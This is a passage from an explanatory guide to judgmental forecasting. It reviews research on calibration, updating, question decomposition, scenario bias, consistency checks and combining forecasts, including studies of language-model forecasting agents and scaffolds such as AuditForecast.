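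However, more information can reduce overconfidence, as it did in a 1986 experiment in which people estimated quantities and gave a range for each. With more information, their estimates improved and their ranges widened. Being asked for a range may have reminded them how wrong they could be, whereas a sports fan only has to choose a winner and say how sure she is.

### Writing down reasons against an answer

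One easy safeguard is to look for evidence against your own judgment. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person first answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they had to list every reason they could find for and against each answer and rate how strong each reason was, which took about three minutes per question.

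Listing reasons cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Nearly half of that gain came from better calibration, and the rest came from more correct answers and better discrimination between right and wrong answers.

In a second experiment, Koriat and colleagues asked people to choose an answer and then write one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, which fits the idea that people think of supporting reasons anyway. With a contrary reason, overconfidence fell from 7.4 points to 5.2. That drop could be chance, but the improvement in calibration was statistically significant. Writing one of each had no significant effect.

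The second experiment offers only modest support for the popular advice to write down one reason why you might be wrong. Eleven of the 66 people told to write contrary reasons wrote mostly supporting ones, and the researchers excluded them, so those who remained may have been better at the task. Listing reasons for and against both answers in the first experiment had a much larger effect. Everyone did this after the normal questions, so practice could explain part of the gain, but performance in the second experiment did not improve from one set of questions to the next. Both experiments also tested memory for facts, and an election forecast can go wrong in more ways than an answer about where the Sabines lived.

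### Small updates and large ones

A forecaster on a long-running question has to adjust their estimate many times. Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found in *Small Steps to Accuracy* that the most accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's tournament made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

This does not prove that making smaller updates would improve anyone's accuracy. People who made small updates did better because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Revising also does not always help. *Going with your Gut* (Singleton, Reade and Brown, 2019) found that players in a football score prediction game tended to make their forecasts worse when they revised them.

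Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement and uncertainty, described earlier, helps explain why frequent updates should usually be small. If a rational forecaster starts at 20%, the squares of her changes, including the last jump to 0% or 100%, should add up to 0.16 on average. Four moves of 20 points would use all of that, while a hundred moves of 2 points would use only a quarter. Someone whose forecast swings by 20 points every week is almost certainly reacting to noise. A single large move can still be right, as it was after the stabbing in the Yellow Sea.

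### What news does to language models' forecasts

Language models face the same problem when they are given news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, 25 on each of six subjects. The models answered once without news and once with up to ten excerpts from articles published before the question opened. Both prompts included a version of Koriat's exercise, in which the models had to list reasons on each side, rate their strength and check for overconfidence.

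The table shows the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers, as an average for all four models and for GPT-5 alone.

| Subject | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
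| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

News helped with finance and sports and hurt with technology and entertainment. Accuracy across all six subjects barely changed, from 64% without news to 62% with it. But GPT-5 did at least as well with news on every subject, so the harm came from the other three models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The subject may matter less than whether a model can tell useful articles from useless ones. However, most of GPT-5's gains amount to one extra correct answer, because each question is worth 4 points in GPT-5's scores.

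Some of the study's Brier scores are unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its reported Brier score was 0.40. If its probability of "yes" had been at least 50% whenever it answered "yes" and at most 50% whenever it answered "no", the score could not have exceeded 0.34, even with every wrong answer given at full confidence. The likely cause is that confidence in "no" was confused with the probability of "yes", the same error that spoiled GPT-5.2's figure in Nel's test.

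Karkar and Chopra identify three ways in which news misled the models. One was that the models gave too much weight to rumours. For example, a model correctly predicted, citing precedent, that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After it was given headlines that such a rise was likely, it predicted that they would, although the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline.

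A forecast can also go wrong when a model confuses two meanings of a term. One model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, as in earlier years. Its search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and it answered as if the question were about that event.

The third is recency bias, in which recent headlines outweigh longer experience. Stories of record highs led a model to raise its probability that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13 from 34% to 54%, but the index fell short. This example is less convincing than the other two. A forecast of 54% is nearly a coin flip, so one outcome cannot show that it was wrong, whereas mistaking an academic programme for a trucking show is an error regardless of the outcome.

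### Agents that search and update

A larger test found a clearer benefit from searching. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) gave six models resolved questions with a simulated date and let them search only articles published before that date. It excluded questions that had opened before a model's training cutoff. The models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly without search and 68.8% with it. When they also had to draw a graph of causes and effects, accuracy fell to 64.4%.

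Most models' Brier scores improved too. With search, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 0.244 to 0.146 and GPT-5.4 from 0.240 to 0.181. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, was an exception. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 59%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.258 to 0.273. As with the football experts, the extra information seems to have raised its confidence more than its accuracy.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested whether an agent makes better use of what it finds if it keeps a record of its beliefs. At each step the agent searches or looks up data, then writes down a probability, its level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy compared it with an agent that had the same tools but no such record, averaging five runs of each. On the 200 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the agents also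 received the current crowd forecast. The scores below are converted from the Brier Index.

| Forecast on market questions | Without belief record | With belief record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Copying the crowd forecast would have scored 0.034. All three agents without a belief record did worse than this, although they could see the crowd forecast and run searches. With only 200 questions, the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with their adjustments adding more noise than information. Keeping a record clearly helped both Gemini models. It did not help GPT-5.4, and Murphy could not establish why.

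The record also made Gemini 3.1 Pro more consistent, reducing the typical spread between runs on the same question from 9 percentage points to 3. Averaging five runs had already removed much of that spread, so greater consistency can explain only part of the improvement.

The agent did better on questions written from databases, such as whether a share price would rise. Using only the base rate for each type of question scored 0.174, while the full agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.139, a statistically significant improvement. No price already summarized public opinion on these questions, so there was more useful information for the agent to find.

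Murphy then replaced the agent's own updates with explicit likelihood ratios. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not. A formula combined these ratings with the starting probability. On 80 questions, the best version, which counted each piece of evidence at only 35% of its rated strength, scored 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities and 0.088 for the agent's own updates. When the model rated raw search results without seeing any earlier evidence, the best weight was 5% or less. At full strength, the ratings would have moved the forecasts too far, as the "Bayesian reasoning" prompt did in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment.

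One of the agent's runs shows how unstable its updates can be. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent started at 50% and fell to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding President Trump's executive order and a change on Google Maps, stayed there through several inconclusive searches, and ended at 28% after noting that the site used static map images that take years to update. The name did not appear. The squares of these changes add up to 0.70, nearly three times the starting uncertainty of 0.25. Yet this run was the most accurate of the five, because the other four didn't take the static maps into account and averaged about 64%.

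### When further reading is worth it

A forecaster can use the break-even condition to estimate an article's value before reading it. If she adjusts correctly, the expected improvement in her Brier score equals the average square of her adjustments. Suppose she is at 30% and thinks an article is equally likely to move her to 40% or 20%. Reading it would improve her expected score by 0.01. If it could only move her to 35% or 25%, the expected improvement would be a quarter as large, and a small amount of noise in her reading would cancel it.

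She should therefore look first for facts that could change the forecast a lot, such as whether a law has already passed, how far a price is from the threshold, or exactly what counts as a "yes". Reading helps less when a market price already reflects the public news, as was the case for Murphy's agents.

It helps to return to a question later, when there is new evidence to find. In Chi and colleagues' test, agents that searched and drew causal graphs answered 62% to 65% of questions correctly early on and 77% to 80% on the day before the questions resolved. A forecaster with two hours for a question will often do better to read for one hour now and one hour in the week before the deadline.

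## Breaking a question into parts and imagining scenarios

Most people would have no idea how many copies a new magazine about raising exotic animals would sell in a year, but they would be fairly sure the number is between 1,000 and 100 million. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) uses this example to argue that people often know more about a quantity than they first think. Forecasters can use that knowledge through decomposition, which means estimating the parts of a question separately and combining the estimates by a rule. For the magazine, they could multiply the number of households by the share that keep exotic animals and the share of those that would subscribe.

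Probabilities multiply when an event needs several steps. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if negotiators sign it and a parliament then ratifies it. If signing has a 60% chance, and ratification has a 70% chance once the treaty is signed, the treaty has a 42% chance of taking effect.

### How errors build up

Errors in the parts compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. Logarithms make longer chains easier to follow, since the log errors of the parts add up to the log error of the product. For example, if six factors each have a typical natural-log error of 0.3, each estimate is usually off by a factor of about 1.35.

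If the six errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the typical log error of the product is 0.3 × √6 ≈ 0.73, a factor of about 2.1. If one mistake pushes all six estimates the same way, the log error is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, a factor of about 6. Shared errors are likely when one person makes every estimate. For example, an investor who admires a company may overestimate the size of its market, its share of that market and the price it can charge.

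Small biases in probabilities compound too. Setting each of six probabilities 10% too low nearly halves their product, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53. If each step really has a 90% chance, the forecast falls from 53% to 28% and the expected Brier score worsens by 0.062. If each step has a 70% chance, the forecast falls from 12% to 6% and the score worsens by only 0.003, although the difference would matter to someone buying insurance against the event.

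Suppose there are *n* parts, each with a typical log error of *σ*, no bias, and a correlation of *r* between the errors of any two parts. Then

typical log error of the product = *σ*√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

Decomposition is more accurate than a single overall guess when this is smaller than the guess's typical log error. The table shows how accurate each of six parts must be.

| Typical error of the overall guess | Largest error allowed in each part, independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Fully shared errors |
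|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Factor of 1.3 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

Six rough estimates can therefore help someone who has almost no idea of the total. But a person who knows the total to within 30% would need to know every part to within about 11% just to match that accuracy, even if the errors were independent.

### Estimating quantities from their parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested the method on 151 students. Some directly answered questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Others estimated parts of the answer, such as the population, the share who smoked and how much smokers smoked, and the researchers combined these estimates. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer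 scores 1.

Decomposition did significantly better than direct estimation in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. It made little difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students already knew to within a factor of about 1.4. For tobacco, it cut the median error from 103 to 2.1 in one group of students, from 18 to 7.4 in another and from 9.0 to 5.7 in a third. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the direct estimates varied so much from group to group.

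The students also had help from two of the researchers and another professor, who had chosen the parts. When 11 students broke up two of the problems themselves, they did worse on both than 11 students who were given the parts, though the differences could be due to chance.

MacGregor and Armstrong later gave ten problems to 280 people and found that decomposition could make estimates much less accurate. The table shows typical errors on six of the problems.

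| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error with decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

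Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or above and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. For the large quantities, dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of three to four times. MacGregor and Armstrong describe a roughly 20-fold improvement because they subtracted one ratio from the other.

Decomposition failed on the immigration problem because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. One part was the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two, and answers reached by decomposition varied more than direct ones. A forecaster would look up the population instead of estimating it.

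MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends breaking an estimate into parts only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. This is usually the case when the total is very uncertain, such as a number in the millions or a quantity in unfamiliar units. It also suggests breaking up the same problem in several ways and reconciling the results, which should reduce any error specific to one breakdown.

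### Breaking up a probability

These experiments used facts from almanacs and company reports. There is much less evidence on yes-or-no forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found research on splitting up series of numbers, such as sales figures, but no good test of multiplying the probabilities of several steps. It suggests that four forecasters could run such a test in under six hours with 70 forecasts. That would be too few, because if the scores varied as much as in Schoenegger and colleagues' comparison of prompts, even a paired test with 70 questions could reliably detect only a change of about 0.04 or more in the Brier score.

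Another way of splitting a probability, by whether some other event happens, has some support. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing if the government wins a by-election and a 20% chance if it loses, and the government has a 50% chance of winning. The bill's overall chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If each of the three estimates has an independent random error of 10 percentage points, the result has a typical error of about 8 points, because averaging the two conditional estimates cancels some of their noise.

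*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by splitting them in this way using a related event. The split answers were more accurate, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. The paper attributes the benefit to a reduction in random errors. However, as in Koriat's experiments, the questions had known answers.

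*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sub-questions help language models, using 500 real forecasts about late 2025. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each forecast, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro was then given this material and made the final forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 without sub-questions to 0.132 with them. The forecasts made with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of resampled sets of questions, slightly below the usual standard for significance.

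The researchers gathered material for the sub-questions two days after the original research, so newer or simply more information might explain the gain. But useful new facts should have improved discrimination, which fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. The gain came from better calibration, as miscalibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The sub-questions may have corrected a bias towards "yes", since the models gave average probabilities of 37% to 42% on the full set of questions and only 29% of the events happened. If so, lowering every forecast might have worked nearly as well.

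Models may also struggle to choose the parts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the sub-questions on which their forecasts would disagree. They compared these with the actual disagreements among repeated forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. The predicted and actual disagreements overlapped less than they would have after random shuffling. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, a model suggested that free throws might matter, but the forecasts differed over how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

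This suggests making several quick forecasts first, seeing where they differ, and researching those points. It does not prove that the models chose useless parts, because a fact can decide a game even if every forecast treats it the same way.

### Why vivid scenarios seem likely

Listing the steps to an event can turn into telling a story, and people tend to overestimate the probability of a good story. The best-known example, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983, describes a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

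People may commit the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem because the longer description resembles her more closely. *Meaningless is better* (2024) lists two other explanations, that people misunderstand "and" or that they average the two probabilities. Averaging would be a serious problem for forecasters. If one event has a 5% chance and another has an 80% chance, the average is 42.5%, but the chance of both happening cannot exceed 5%.

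Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and gave a higher answer. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story more convincing.

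Language models may answer the Linda problem correctly without applying the rule behind it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which answered the original version correctly in all 500 trials. It answered an edited version incorrectly in all 500 trials, with an average confidence of about 95%.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a more general account. People judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. If *s*(A) is the support that a person finds for description A, and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, then

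judged probability of A = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Breaking an event into parts tends to make people judge it more likely, even though the event is the same. In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of US deaths were from natural causes. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. The true figure is above 90%, so the separate estimates came closer. Listing the ways an event can happen is useful when people would otherwise forget some of them, but harmful when they already overestimate the event's chances.

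In a 1991 review, Koehler found that explaining or imagining an outcome makes people more confident that it will happen. To explain why a government will fall, a forecaster has to assume for a moment that it will, and she then interprets the evidence as if that were true. This may be why volunteers in a study by Koriat and colleagues did better when they had to argue for and against both answers.

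In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested how imagining scenarios affected experts' forecasts. Specialists on Canada and Japan considered several possible futures in growing detail and gave each a probability. The futures were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but after the exercise they added up to more. The experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, inflated their totals more than those who relied on one big idea, probably because the foxes could see more ways for each future to come about.

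Suppose three futures are equally likely and an expert gives each a 50% chance, for a total of 150%. Her average Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.22 if she gives each one third (lower is better). Dividing each probability by 1.5 corrects this. The correction works less well when she has imagined one future much more vividly than the others, because that future still gets too large a share of the probability.

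### When a long chain makes an event look too unlikely

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make an event look too unlikely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of clearing each one, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination. Trump won it. One outcome cannot prove the 2% estimate wrong, but critics saw a general flaw in the method, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

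Yudkowsky's main objection concerns how people estimate the later steps. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and those successes are evidence that the forecaster had underestimated the candidate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance of clearing each of six hurdles, and an 80% chance that he is weak, with a 40% chance at each. Before the race, his chance at any single hurdle is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. His real chance of clearing all six is

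0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%.

Multiplying the separate probabilities for each hurdle gives a result that is too low by a factor of seven, because the candidate's chance of clearing a later hurdle is higher once he has cleared the earlier ones. His chance at the second hurdle is 58% after he has cleared the first, and his chance at the sixth is 87% after he has cleared the first five.

People may also hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps lowers the estimate even when some of them are almost certain. And a chain covers only one route to the event. If the candidate could also win in two other ways, each with an independent 5% chance, the total chance of winning would be about 11%, not 1.6%.

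The case for multiplying probabilities is that some steps are necessary and people neglect them. Kahneman's textbook team and the students with late theses had plausible plans in which too many things had to go right. Similarly, Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced that it intended to do something, their questions about whether it would do so within three months almost always resolved "no". The conjunction fallacy is also well documented, whereas the essay on question decomposition found mostly conceptual arguments for the claim that long chains give answers that are too low. People have used such chains for many kinds of forecast, including when advanced AI will arrive, but there are few outcomes so far to settle the dispute.

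A forecaster can check a chain of steps by working backwards from a direct answer. If she would have said 20% without the breakdown, six equally likely steps would each need a probability of 0.2^(1/6), or about 76%. She can then ask whether 76% is too high for each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. If 76% seems reasonable, her separate estimates were probably too low. She can also take as much care in listing the ways the event could fail to happen as the ways it could happen.

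### Multiplying odds in the AuditForecast scaffold

Multiplying a base rate's odds by several likelihood ratios works only if each ratio reflects new information. A base rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25. Two independent factors that each double the odds raise them to 1, or 50%. If the second factor repeats the first, the odds should be only 0.5, or 33%. Counting the same information twice worsens the expected Brier score by 0.028.

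Cao and colleagues built this requirement into AuditForecast, the three-stage scaffold that made GPT-5.4 less dependent on reasoning effort.

1. **Base probability.** The model looks up the current situation and chooses a quantitative method if one suits the question. It then searches for the figures that the method needs and runs code to calculate the probability.
2. **Other factors.** The model looks for evidence that the base calculation leaves out. It drops anything the calculation already covers and merges factors with the same underlying cause.
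3. **Combination.** The model gives each remaining factor a likelihood ratio, above 1 if it favours "yes" and below 1 if it favours "no". Code multiplies the ratios and the base odds, then converts the result back into a probability.

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. They stood at $296.71, and recent prices and options suggested a typical daily move of 1.53%. A standard formula that assumes no upward or downward trend gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The model then considered falling stock futures (a ratio of 0.85), the shares' repeated failure to stay above $300 (0.78), and strong earnings and a share buyback (1.12). The final odds were

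0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 ≈ 0.229,

or a probability of 19%. Three agents built for long research projects gave 75%, 45% and 43%, after roughly twice as many searches. The most optimistic one cited Apple's momentum and analysts' targets but never calculated how often a stock moves that far in the time available. The shares closed below $300.

Cao and colleagues tested the scaffold on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026. They compared it with an ordinary search agent using the same model, and with the market price when the agent made its forecast. The table shows Brier scores.

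| Model and market | Ordinary search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

AuditForecast beat the ordinary agent every time, and GPT-5.4 with the scaffold beat both markets. On Polymarket, most of the benefit came from questions about prices. GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.160 to 0.126 on cryptocurrencies. On sports, it improved only from 0.254 to 0.252, which is about as good as always saying 50%. On FutureX, the score improved from 0.127 to 0.092, but on only 49 questions, and the reported averages imply that about five of them produced more than half the gain.

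GPT-5.4 answered 782 questions on the two markets, but many of their outcomes were correlated. For example, hopes of a ceasefire with Iran lifted the whole stock market, which affected every share-price question resolving on April 22. Every question also resolved within a week, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of distant events.

### What the steps of the scaffold contribute

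The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the scaffold on 37 Polymarket events.

| Version of the scaffold | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0764 |
| Adding and subtracting percentage points instead of multiplying odds | 0.0807 |
| Weighing the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No check that factors lie outside the base calculation | 0.0817 |
| No check for overlap between factors | 0.0824 |

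All four changes worsened the score, but only by 0.004 to 0.006. With 37 events, differences this small could easily be due to chance, and two or three surprising outcomes could reverse the order.

The overlap check changed the forecasts as intended. It merged factors in 43% of the events, and in those events the model kept an average of 1.1 factors with the check and 2.6 without it. Its typical adjustment multiplied or divided the odds by 1.17 with the check and by 1.28 without it. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, still found double counting at a rate of 8.7% with the check, compared with 12.7% without it.

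Cao and colleagues also had an AI judge compare the factors in stock forecasts with what happened next. It rated 73% of the directions as correct and 66% of the sizes as reasonable. The model overstated factors much more often than it understated them. These figures are rough because the judge knew the outcome, and a sound reason to expect a fall looks wrong if the share price rises. Still, Murphy also found that a model's likelihood ratios were too strong.

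This helps explain why a formal recipe might work when the bare "Bayesian reasoning" prompt made forecasts worse. With that prompt, the model had to make up a starting probability, judge every piece of evidence and do the arithmetic itself. AuditForecast calculates the starting probability from data where it can, removes some of the repeated evidence and usually makes only small adjustments. On 369 questions about whether a value would pass a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.098 and the full method scored 0.094. Two specialised statistical models scored about 0.124.

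Another comparison suggests that listing and weighting evidence is not enough. On 149 questions, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to list evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights by any method. It almost always started from 50% and added or subtracted points. It did worse than AuditForecast, scoring 0.124 against 0.115 on Polymarket and 0.160 against 0.146 on Kalshi. But GPT-5.4 is much newer than the models that did badly with the Bayesian prompt, and the questions were different. Finding out how much the instructions matter would require giving both sets to the same model on the same questions.

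### Making related forecasts agree

Some of the errors described above are visible before any outcome is known, because the forecasts contradict one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) formally tests for this by taking questions with a known logical relationship and measuring how far the forecasts depart from it. One of its measures uses arbitrage, a bet that makes money whatever happens. For example, a forecaster might be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an event happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. Anyone who sells her both gains 20 cents either way.

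Correcting a contradiction is harder than finding it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and this change makes it wrong.

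The pair as a whole still improves, because the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0² + 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025. A basic result in geometry shows that, for constraints like these, the smallest correction never worsens the combined expected Brier score of the related forecasts, but it can worsen the score on the one question that a forecaster cares about.

Yuan and colleagues tried to do better by using the reasons behind each forecast. For every question in a ForecastBench sample, a model wrote related questions, such as ones about the opposite event or alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser versions of the original. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each one separately. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and their reasoning together and revise the probabilities.

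On 1,587 test questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. The table compares it with simpler methods and with versions that lack one component.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that removes contradictions | −2.8% |
| Telling GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% |
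| Full method, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Full method, without related questions | −8.9% |
| Full method, without training for consistency | −9.7% |

Removing the written reasoning eliminated more than two thirds of the gain in accuracy. Consistency itself contributed little, since the model did just as well without training for consistency, and almost as well when it read ten answers to the same question instead of answers to related ones. The advantage over averaging ten forecasts could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 made its forecasts perfectly consistent when told to, but they became less accurate.

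Consistency checks are better for finding mistakes than for measuring skill, because a forecaster who gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance passes the simplest check without knowing anything. A forecaster can run that check on herself by answering a question and, a day later, its opposite. If she gives 40% to "yes" and 75% to "no", the second answer implies 25% for "yes". She could average 40% and 25% to get 32.5%, but it would be better to find out why they differ.

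## Combining forecasts, debating them, and replacing judgment with a rule

Aggregation means combining several forecasts for the same question into one. The forecaster who averages her own 40% and 25% is already doing this, but the forecasts more often come from different people or from repeated runs of a language model. Averaging takes no extra thought about the question, so it is an easier alternative to methods that do.

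### What an average cannot remove

Suppose *n* forecasts each have a random error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Then

variance of the average's error = *σ*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The second part shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first does not. The table shows the typical error of the average, in percentage points, when each forecast alone is typically 10 points off.

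| Forecasts averaged | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their forecasts can never be more accurate than averaging about 3.3 (1/0.3) independent ones, however many forecasters there are. At any correlation, averaging five forecasts achieves four fifths of the reduction in variance possible with an unlimited number.

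Averaging forecasts does not reduce a bias that every forecaster shares. If every forecaster is 10 points too high, so is the average. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example from language models that judge other models' answers. Such a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, and may also favour longer answers. Asking in both orders and averaging the results cancels the first bias, because swapping the answers reverses it. The preference for longer answers remains, because it favours the same answer in both orders.

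Shared error seems to be common among professional forecasters. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested economists' forecasts collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found that 85% of the collective predictions were unlikely to have come from averaging unbiased forecasts. A shock that nobody foresaw could also push every forecast off in the same direction, so economists don't necessarily always lean the same way.

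### What different ways of combining do

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the model of bias, information and noise to combined forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Thirty days before questions resolved, taking a simple average of untrained individuals' probabilities reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. But the average was also more biased and less informed than the typical individual, which worsened the score by 0.02, so the net improvement was about 0.05.

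The extra bias comes from the limits of the probability scale. A forecast that should be 97% can be far too low but only slightly too high, so an average of such forecasts is too close to 50%. One remedy is to use the normal curve to convert the probabilities to a scale without limits, average them, and convert the result back. Forecasts of 99% and 50% average to 74.5% directly and to about 88% this way. In the tournament data, this method kept nearly all of the noise reduction and avoided most of the extra bias.

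Averaging loses information because it treats every disagreement as noise. If nine forecasters give a bill a 20% chance of becoming law, and a tenth who has just read that it was signed says 95%, the average is 27.5%. In a prediction market, the tenth forecaster could keep buying until the price reflected what she knew.

The results fit that picture. The project's prediction markets reduced bias and noise and gathered information. They improved on individual forecasts more than any other method that used no past scores. A Bayesian method that estimates how much of the disagreement reflects different knowledge also improved in all three ways, and about half of its improvement came from reducing noise. The market results are less certain than the others because they come only from the tournament's second year.

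No method reliably beat averaging the superforecasters' forecasts. Satopää and colleagues infer that each superforecaster had little information the others lacked, so most of their remaining disagreement was noise. For distant events, about which few people have private knowledge, they suggest a similar approach of giving everyone the relevant base rates and then averaging their forecasts.

Someone combining forecasts of a quantity can average either the probabilities or the ends of the ranges. Suppose one person expects a job to take 10 to 14 days and another expects 20 to 24. Averaging their probabilities gives each range about half the chance and leaves almost none for the days between. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 15 to 19 days. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, averaging the ends can produce narrower and better calibrated forecasts. This makes sense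 if both people are making random errors around a common view, but if they disagree about which of two things will happen, it gives a confident forecast that neither of them believes.

### Averaging your own guesses

A person who has no group to consult can answer the same question twice. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning for a second, different guess, some immediately and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) give the average squared errors in *Measuring the crowd within again*.

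| Second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
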